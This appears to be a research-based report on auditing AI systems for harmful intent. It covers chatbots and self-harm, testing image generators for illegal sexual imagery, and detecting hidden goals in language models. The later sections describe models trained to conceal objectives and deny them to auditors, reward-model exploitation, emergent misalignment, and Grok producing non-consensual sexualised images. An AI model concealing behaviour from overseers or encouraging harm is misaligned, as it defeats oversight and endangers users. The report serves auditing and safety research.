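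*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, examined real chatbot conversations with people who reported psychological harm. It identified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%, or about seven replies. With so few cases, the true rate of encouragement or facilitation for such users could easily be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The 9.9% figure also combines encouragement with practical help, which an audit of purpose would need to separate.

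Fewer tests cover violence. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) covers it through simulated conversations based on 18 reported cases of harm, ranging from eating disorders to suicide and homicide. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests for emotional attachment, which often features in lawsuits. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models, and two grading models scored how far each chatbot reinforced a user's growing dependence.

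The nonprofit FAR.AI's 2025 Attempt to Persuade Eval tests whether a model will try to change the mind of another model that plays a person. It covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to joining a terrorist group, and a third model judges whether the first one tried. Many leading models often tried to persuade, even on plainly harmful topics. Counting attempts suits the Texas clause, since the state does not have to show that anyone acted on the encouragement. But the test instructs the model to persuade, so it mainly measures how often the model fails to refuse.

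### Comparing versions and competitors

A rate is easier to interpret next to the rates for similar products and for earlier versions of the same product. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 conversations with each of three chatbots and gets these invented results:

| Conversations with this behaviour | Competitor | Companion chatbot before June update | After June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to refuse | 60 | 62 | 58 |
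| Agreeing | 40 | 45 | 90 |
| Encouraging | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| Raising it unprompted | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The chatbot became much more insistent after the update, and the increases are too large to be due to chance. The update barely changed how often it refuses, so weaker safeguards are not the explanation. The auditor can now ask for the change history for June, the grading instructions and any test results, instead of requesting everything about safety.

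The cause may still be innocent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the company released the update because its other tests looked good. On that account, OpenAI was trying to produce answers that users liked and overlooked a warning, which looks more like carelessness than purpose. If the company had kept the update after learning that it encouraged self-harm, that would look more deliberate.

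An auditor should also test the product people use. When Moore and colleagues reran their conversations through GPT-4o, the model facilitated harm in 6.7% of replies, compared with 11.7% in the originals, most of which had also used GPT-4o. They had chosen those conversations for being harmful, so some fall was likely. But their test also lacked the system prompts and memory that ChatGPT may have had at the time. If an auditor suspects that memory contributes to the harm, testing with it switched off could miss the problem, so the best design is to run the same conversations with memory on and off.

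### Why 3,000 clean conversations are not enough

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 conversations and the chatbot never encourages self-harm. The true rate could still be about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no incidents is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. By the statistical rule of three, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

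3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

0.001 × 10,000,000 conversations = 10,000 incidents

A popular chatbot can have ten million conversations in much less than a day. To bring the upper limit on the incident rate down to ten in ten million, the auditor would need about three million conversations with no incidents.

An audit needs fewer tests if it concentrates on the conversations where the danger is greatest. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal user, or 10,000 in ten million. If the auditor runs all 3,000 tests on simulated suicidal users and finds no incitement, the upper limit is 0.1% of those 10,000 conversations, or about ten incidents. This works only if simulated users behave like real ones, and it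 does not cover a chatbot that raises self-harm with someone who never mentioned it.

The calculation is also valid only if the grader makes no errors and the conversations are independent. If the grader misses half of the incidents, the upper limit doubles. If the auditor used 30 simulated users 100 times each, the 3,000 conversations contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

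If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 0.1% of conversations, that would be terrible for public safety but weak evidence that its developer built it for that purpose. A developer with that aim would presumably have built a chatbot that did it more often. The exception is when the rate is low overall but high for one group, such as teenagers who talk to one particular character. An auditor should therefore look at how the incidents are distributed across groups as well as how many there are.

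### What the Garcia and Raine lawsuits treat as evidence

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. The judge allowed most of the claims to continue, including the claim that the app's design was defective. The suit has since settled without a court deciding what the company intended. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports the settlement and Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026.

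Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In February 2026 a judge grouped their case with 11 others, over their objection, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

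The plaintiffs in these cases rely heavily on three design choices:

- **Engagement.** The petition to group the cases alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, through flattery, human-like empathy and persistent attempts to prolong conversations.
- **Memory.** It alleges that ChatGPT "stockpiled intimate personal details", which deepened that dependency.
- **Shortened testing.** The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into about a week so that it could launch before a Google event.

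Even if true, these allegations would not satisfy the Texas clause. The alleged aim is dependency, and a company that profits from dependent users has no obvious reason to want them to die. Memory also has an ordinary use, which is to save users from explaining a problem twice. Shortened testing is evidence of recklessness, but it is slight evidence against purpose, because a company that skips tests learns less about what its product does.

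In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. They claim that OpenAI first told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and later told it to stay in such conversations. A deliberate rule change is better evidence of intent than a missed test, since somebody wrote the new rule and presumably gave a reason. But such a change could also have a good reason, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person alone. The drafts and messages behind the new rule would show whether OpenAI was trying to protect users or prolong conversations.

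OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count doesn't show how often ChatGPT raised the subject unprompted, because a reply that recommends a crisis line also mentions suicide. Neither side's total means much until someone sorts the replies into the four behaviours and notes which came first.

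The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had information about the danger, although an automated flag that no employee reads is weak proof of knowledge and weaker proof of an aim. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn.

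Four of the other families make claims closer to the Texas clause. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that they accuse OpenAI of violating a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They use the alleged violation to support negligence claims, so they could still win by proving ordinary carelessness if they cannot prove that anything was deliberate. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 also have a claim that is easier to prove. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users, but their main claim is that OpenAI falsely promised safety.

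## How can an image generator be tested for banned sexual material?

Testing whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse images is legally riskier than testing how a chatbot handles conversations about self-harm, because in many countries every successful test creates an image that is illegal to make or possess. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), this liability meant developers could not carry out such tests. Fake nude images of adults are easier to test for because an adult volunteer can consent.

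### Legal cover for testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets British ministers give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults. The defence can cover testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to produce the forbidden material, and whether anyone could use it to do so.

The ministers' power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects no tester until ministers make regulations and then authorise that tester. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, under the procedure named in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The government has suggested authorising AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for breaking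 the conditions. A journalist or academic without authorisation could not use the defence.

The list of offences omits the new offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. An auditor who fine-tunes a model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed might seem to be adapting it to produce such images. A reasonable person would probably see this as a safety test, and the offence has its own defence for preventing crime, but a cautious auditor would want the legal position settled before testing.

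In recital 13 of its regulation, the European Union says that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) to check whether a system complies. This depends on whether national law provides a defence, so the same test could be legal in one member state and a crime in another. The recital does not mention the ban on intimate images of adults. An auditor testing for those images would have to rely on consent.

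US federal law has traditionally had no general exception for safety testing, and it treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real child. One defence to possession covers people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, but this is little use to an auditor who must show that a result is repeatable. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, has argued that Congress should protect testers who act in good faith. For images of adults, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing intimate images without consent. A tester who uses a consenting adult volunteer and publishes nothing should therefore be safe under that act, though state laws vary.

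### What would "reproducible" mean as a number?

The EU's test on safeguards covers only a "reproducible" outcome. The regulation does not specify how often an outcome must occur to count as reproducible, so an auditor has to choose a measure and justify it.

A sensible test for sexual images of adults would use photographs of volunteers and a set of plainly worded requests fixed before testing starts. The auditor would submit each request many times through the ordinary product. Two reviewers would then compare each result with the legal definition, which excludes cartoons and pictures of people in underwear.

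Suppose 12 of 600 requests produce a forbidden image. The success rate is 2%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3.5%. That sounds low, but people who want such an image will try more than once. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

A determined user would therefore probably succeed within an evening. An auditor should report both figures, since the developer will quote the 2% and the authority will quote the 64%. A second tester should repeat the test from a different account, because the first account's history or settings might explain the result.

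### How much technical work is "significant"?

The developer is responsible only for outcomes that people can reach without "significant technical modification", a phrase the recitals do not define. The auditor can record how much time, money and skill each route takes, and whether it changes the model's weights. The last column of this table is a prediction of how an authority would decide.

| What the tester does | Significant modification? |
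|---|---|
| Makes a plain request | No |
| Rewords the request or tries again | No |
| Switches off a filter through an ordinary setting | Probably not |
| Installs an add-on that somebody else has trained | Unclear |
| Fine-tunes the model on sexual images | Probably |

The middle rows matter most for open models, which people can download and change. Koever notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that whoever removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the result. That does not necessarily clear the original developer. If anyone can remove a filter in a minute, the developer should have foreseen that people would, and the filter was probably never adequate.

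Koever also reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Auditors can partly address this concern by measuring the skill and time needed to defeat a developer's safeguards, which distinguishes safeguards that take an expert weeks to defeat from those a novice can bypass in a few clicks.

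### Judging safeguards before and after a report

An auditor can test whether a developer corrects reported misuse, as the EU requires, by reporting a failure through the channel open to ordinary users, noting how long the company takes to respond, and repeating the tests. These invented results show why the second round needs new requests as well as the old ones:

| Forbidden images | Before the report | Two weeks after |
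|---|---|---|
| The reported requests | 30 of 300 (10%) | 0 of 300 |
| Similar requests that nobody reported | 27 of 300 (9%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |

The company has blocked the reported wording but left the underlying problem almost unchanged. An auditor who repeated only the reported requests would have concluded that the fix fully worked.

The auditor should also submit lawful requests, such as a medical illustration or a virtual clothes fitting, both of which the EU ban does not cover. A filter that refuses all of these may be stricter than the law requires. The auditor can also use this test to check a developer's claim that a stricter filter would ruin the product.

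A company that reads the report and changes nothing is in the same position as the developer in version B of the hiring tool. It knows about the problem, but an investigator would still have to find out why it did nothing.

### Tests that create no illegal images

Child protection organisations and police keep databases of known abuse images. Software can turn each image into a digital fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. It can then compare these fingerprints with those of a model's training images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links that developers had used to train image generators. He confirmed about 1,000 images of abuse with help from a Canadian child protection centre.

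Matching files against a database finds only material that is already in it. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the UK police database holds millions of files, but that a border scan using it misses new material. Finding no matches also can't prove that a model is safe, because the model can combine things it learned from separate lawful images. A match is weak evidence of the developer's purpose, unless the developer had received a list of matches and trained on them anyway.

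With the developer's help, an auditor can also test one part of a system at a time. For example, with the image generator switched off, the auditor could send forbidden requests to the filter that screens users' text and count how many it accepts. An organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images could run the output filter on them and report only the error rate. These tests can show that a filter is weak, but not what the image generator would have produced from an accepted request.

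Testers can also use a lawful stand-in, such as a realistic picture of an adult who does not exist. If a generator refuses to undress the stand-in, that is reassuring, because it may be refusing all nudity. If it produces the image, the result is harder to interpret, because the EU ban protects identifiable people and the developer can claim that its system would have recognised and refused a picture of a real person.

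In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used Google's search tools to look for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or similar material. They generated no images and did not download or store any they found. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 22 members they found "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool. This method can't measure a tool's safeguards, but a gateway page is good evidence of what its owner wants visitors to do. It would also be evidence against the tool's operator if the operator paid for the referrals.

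### Grok's image edits

The chatbot Grok caused two scandals in 2025 after its instructions were altered, and a larger one that winter with the images it generated. In late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people, mostly women, in photographs that others had posted. Grok published the results as replies. Many showed people in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing, and some appeared to show children.

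The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than the original count supports. The campaign group that made the count included people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so many of the images would fall outside the EU's definitions. The group also did not examine users' requests, so its total mixes edited photographs with people Grok had invented. The figure rests on only about 100 images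 in the sample, so chance alone could have made it a fifth too high or too low. These limits don't make the episode minor, but an authority enforcing the new bans would have to classify the images again.

AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that X at first blamed users for their prompts. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers. This restriction is ambiguous evidence of the company's attitude, because payment details make abusers easier to identify, but the company also earns money from their subscriptions. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

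Reuters then ran a test similar to the volunteer test described above. Nine of its reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), sometimes after reporters had told it that the subject did not consent. In a second round it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), a drop that could be due to chance. The images may not have been explicit enough to meet the EU's definition, but Grok complied with most requests in both rounds, so the result is reproducible on any reasonable reading.

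Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms. Biometric Update reported in February that, by Wired's count, 37 US state attorneys general had acted against xAI. Of these, 35 had signed a letter demanding stronger prevention. Since 2 December, the new EU bans have applied to the version of Grok offered in Europe, but they cannot apply to images Grok made in January.

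### Apps that announce their purpose

An authority would need to test Grok repeatedly and examine its safeguards closely to prove a breach, because most of what the chatbot does is lawful. A breach by a dedicated "nudification" site is much easier to prove, because its name and advertising show what it is for, and many such sites let users choose from a menu of sex acts. An auditor can get strong evidence of the site's intended purpose without generating an image, by saving a copy of the page and confirming that people in the EU can use the service.

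The research group AI Forensics audited small image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web reports that only 3% of the tools moderated their own output. It describes one of them that had never been advertised for adult use, so an auditor would have to test its safeguards instead of relying on its marketing.

### Did the sites close when the EU ban began?

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives the same count for that afternoon, citing research for Green members of the European Parliament, and adds that the unreachable site was governed by Estonian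 law. The two reports share traffic figures, so they may not be independent.

Being reachable does not by itself prove that a site is in breach, because it could in theory have recently started checking consent. To test this, Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they had consent. Anyone can do this, so it is not the reliable proof of consent that the EU expects.

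But the picture did not show a real person, so the test could not establish how the sites handle photographs of real people. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process photographs or to have a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people donate. The second is more realistic, since anonymous operators abroad are unlikely to open their systems to inspectors. A volunteer could consent to the test without giving the site any proof of consent. If the site still produced the image, it would presumably also produce one of someone who had never agreed. The volunteer would have to accept that the site might keep the photograph.

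Removing nudification tools from app stores seems to have been easier than closing the websites. When the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) examined ten nudification sites, it found no dedicated apps in Apple's or Google's stores, but Google's search engine led straight to pages that listed the websites. Mantzarlis found that the sites also depend on services from mainstream companies, including Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Authorities may find those companies easier to reach than the sites' operators.

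The European Commission is responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. National authorities will have to handle most of the small sites. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, according to Koever. But *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, a week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. An auditor in Brussels with good evidence against a nudification site might therefore have found no Belgian authority ready to act on it.

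## Can examining a model reveal a purpose its developer has hidden?

A developer can hide a purpose by training it into a model, without leaving a rule in the code or an instruction in the system prompt. Researchers have planted secret goals and habits in language models and asked auditors to find them. The auditors often succeed, though this depends heavily on how the researchers planted the goal or habit. Finding a hidden goal or habit also doesn't show why the model has it.

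### How a goal gets in without an instruction

Suppose the company in version A of the hiring tool wants to hide its age rule. It has a language model score 10,000 applications, with an instruction to mark down anyone over 55. It then trains a second model on the applications and scores, without the instruction. The second model learns the penalty from the examples, but an auditor who searches its code and system prompt will find nothing about age.

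In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on those sequences, leaving out the instruction. The trained model gave some harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with numbers.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model in a way that made it misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways nobody wanted. The model then generated number sequences. These often included numbers such as 666, which might have made a reader suspicious. The researchers removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. An auditor could therefore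 read all of the training data and see only ordinary numbers.

Ordinary tests can miss a planted behavior because it may appear only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained some models to misbehave only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. Some of their models without a trigger seemed normal until the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, which resembled the training examples.

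Asking the model directly may not help either, since a developer can train it to deny the habit.

### The auditing game of March 2025

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model that concealed it. They described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wanted a model that would write whatever reward models score highly, even if users would dislike it. They proceeded as follows:

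1. They trained a language model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models. One claimed flaw was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate.
2. They trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and trained it not to reveal the objective.
3. They checked that it also exploited flaws it had only read about. It did, which suggested that it had learned a general objective instead of a list of tricks.
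4. They gave the model to four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training method, and asked them to find any worrying behaviour and its cause.

Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts to get around the model's concealment, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it did not find the objective.

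The lack of access probably explains the failure. A tester who gets a recipe with chocolate where it doesn't belong can see that it is odd, but can't tell from the recipe how it relates to the model's other oddities. The documents describing that connection were in the training data. But the teams also differed in their members and methods, so one failure among four teams is weak evidence about the effect of access.

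Later work suggests that auditors can do without the training data if they can examine the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the same model to AI agents equipped with a new tool. In this tool, one copy of the model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Agents with the tool found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents without it, and could do so without the training data.

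The tool's descriptions are readable but not always true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may include a king whom the passage never mentions. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions are usually right about the general theme, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. An auditor can reasonably use the descriptions to decide what to test next, but it would be dangerous to use them as evidence in a case about intent, because a single invented detail could mislead the court.

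### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

The auditing game used a single model, so it could not show whether the same methods work on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours resemble conduct that the laws in this report cover. Some models favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others steer conversations to make the user emotionally attached.

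The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Applying each combination of planting and concealment methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

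The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers compared how much other tools added. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. These are the results for six of the 13 set-ups:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
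| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The start of the model's reply written for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

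The three best tools don't require access to the model's weights. They probably work because the researchers trained the models to hide the behaviour when replying as an assistant, and these tools take the model out of that role. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the model trained on documents.

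Success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A developer that wanted to hide a purpose would presumably train the model the second way, so the 58% is little reassurance to an auditor.

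Tools that look inside the model raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it for both groups with stronger concealment training. The agent caused some of the failures. On a model that cheated at programming problems, one tool found internal features about programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent would probably do better, so these success rates may understate what auditors can now achieve.

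A more serious problem was that the adjustment for honesty often made models produce confessions to faults they did not have, which the agent wasted time investigating. A regulator that quoted one of these confessions would be accusing the developer on false evidence.

AuditBench also cannot show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent developer, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had instructions to find one. An auditor investigating a real company does not know whether there is anything to find, and an agent that always makes ten guesses would report ten suspected behaviours even if the model had none.

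### The traces that narrow training leaves

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the model it came from can compare them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded how their internal activity differed over the first few words. They averaged the differences and translated the result into words. They also amplified the average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's internal activity to see what the model would write.

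The results were surprisingly easy to interpret. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the translated words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista, it wrote about high-growth shares instead.

The researchers tried this on 33 models and gave the results to an AI agent. With these results and five questions, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The standard was fairly lenient, since naming the general subject was often enough. Under a stricter standard that required some of the details, the figures were 30% and 1%.

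These traces are easy to reduce. Minder and colleagues think they arise because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model carries that subject into everything it processes. When they added one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces shrank substantially. With one unrelated text for every training example, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The models also learned the planted material less well, but for some models the loss was small. A developer could reduce the traces without trying to hide anything, since mixing in ordinary data is a sensible way to train. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

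For the hiring tool, a trace would also be hard to interpret. Words about jobs and CVs would be expected. "Retirement" or "pension" would be more suspicious, but a tool that learned from prejudiced recruiters might show them too.

Researchers have since extended this kind of comparison. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models that do not share an origin, which is useful when a developer will not release the earlier version or built its model from scratch.

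### How far can auditors rely on these tools?

The tools' developers are cautious about them. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith).

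Lindsey also says auditors will need such tools more because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. An auditor who reads only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what produced the answer.

Theory sets a limit too, because researchers have proved that some planted behaviours can escape detection by any practical test.

An audit that finds no hidden purpose shows only that those auditors, with the tools and access they had, didn't find one. This is very little evidence that the model has none, unless the same auditors have recently found behaviours planted in similar models as a test.

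### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

A positive result has a different weakness, because a model can acquire a harmful disposition that its developer never wanted. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no explanation. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

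Their comparisons help to narrow down the cause:

| Training examples | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, given to users who had asked for ordinary help | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, given to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class | No |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No |

The first and third rows contain the same code, and only the users' requests differ. This led the researchers to suggest that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers. If the assistant in the examples seems to be harming people who trust it, the model learns to behave the same way elsewhere. Why this happens remains an open question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so an auditor who asks only a few questions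 could easily misjudge how misaligned a model is.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Suppose a company fine-tunes its companion chatbot on reckless sports advice because it wants the chatbot to sound adventurous, and the chatbot starts urging unhappy users to hurt themselves. An auditor would be right to report that the chatbot encourages self-harm, but the Texas incitement clause would not apply, because the company did not intend this.

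The company would have less of an excuse under the EU's manipulation ban, where foreseeability matters. Betley and colleagues first published the effect in February 2025, so a developer that trains a model on harmful advice today has had ample warning that the harm may spread.

A developer also could not plausibly blame every harmful disposition on a few bad examples. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the model became broadly misaligned. If that holds more widely, a broadly misaligned model suggests that somebody assembled a training set of mostly harmful material. The auditor can then ask who assembled it and for what purpose.

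Training can also fall short of what a developer intends. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape its model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a model's conduct in one area, good or bad, is weak evidence of what its developer wanted in another.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code for Tibet?

A real language model, DeepSeek-R1, has shown a pattern that looks much more deliberate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so any filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not affect the results.

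The testers wrote 50 programming tasks and used 121 versions of one sentence in the system prompt. Each version gave the model a detail irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination of task and sentence five times, making 30,250 requests, and a second language model graded the code. The grader was right about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

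DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%.

That comparison alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. With 121 versions to compare, chance could easily produce one or two gaps that large. The broader pattern is more convincing. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, all subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive, each led to significantly less secure code.

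CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the model wrote insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it to do so. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. That training may have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, and the association may have affected its programming. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is at least as plausible as DeepSeek setting out to sabotage software for the party's opponents. Most of the code for Tibet was still sound, so sabotage of this kind would have been an unreliable way to harm anyone.

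CrowdStrike's other finding is better evidence of design. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning sometimes included a comment that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the program, but the model then gave a one-line refusal. Developers commonly train models to refuse requests, and they usually do so deliberately. Even so, DeepSeek may have intended the model to avoid political arguments about Falun Gong without having considered programming requests.

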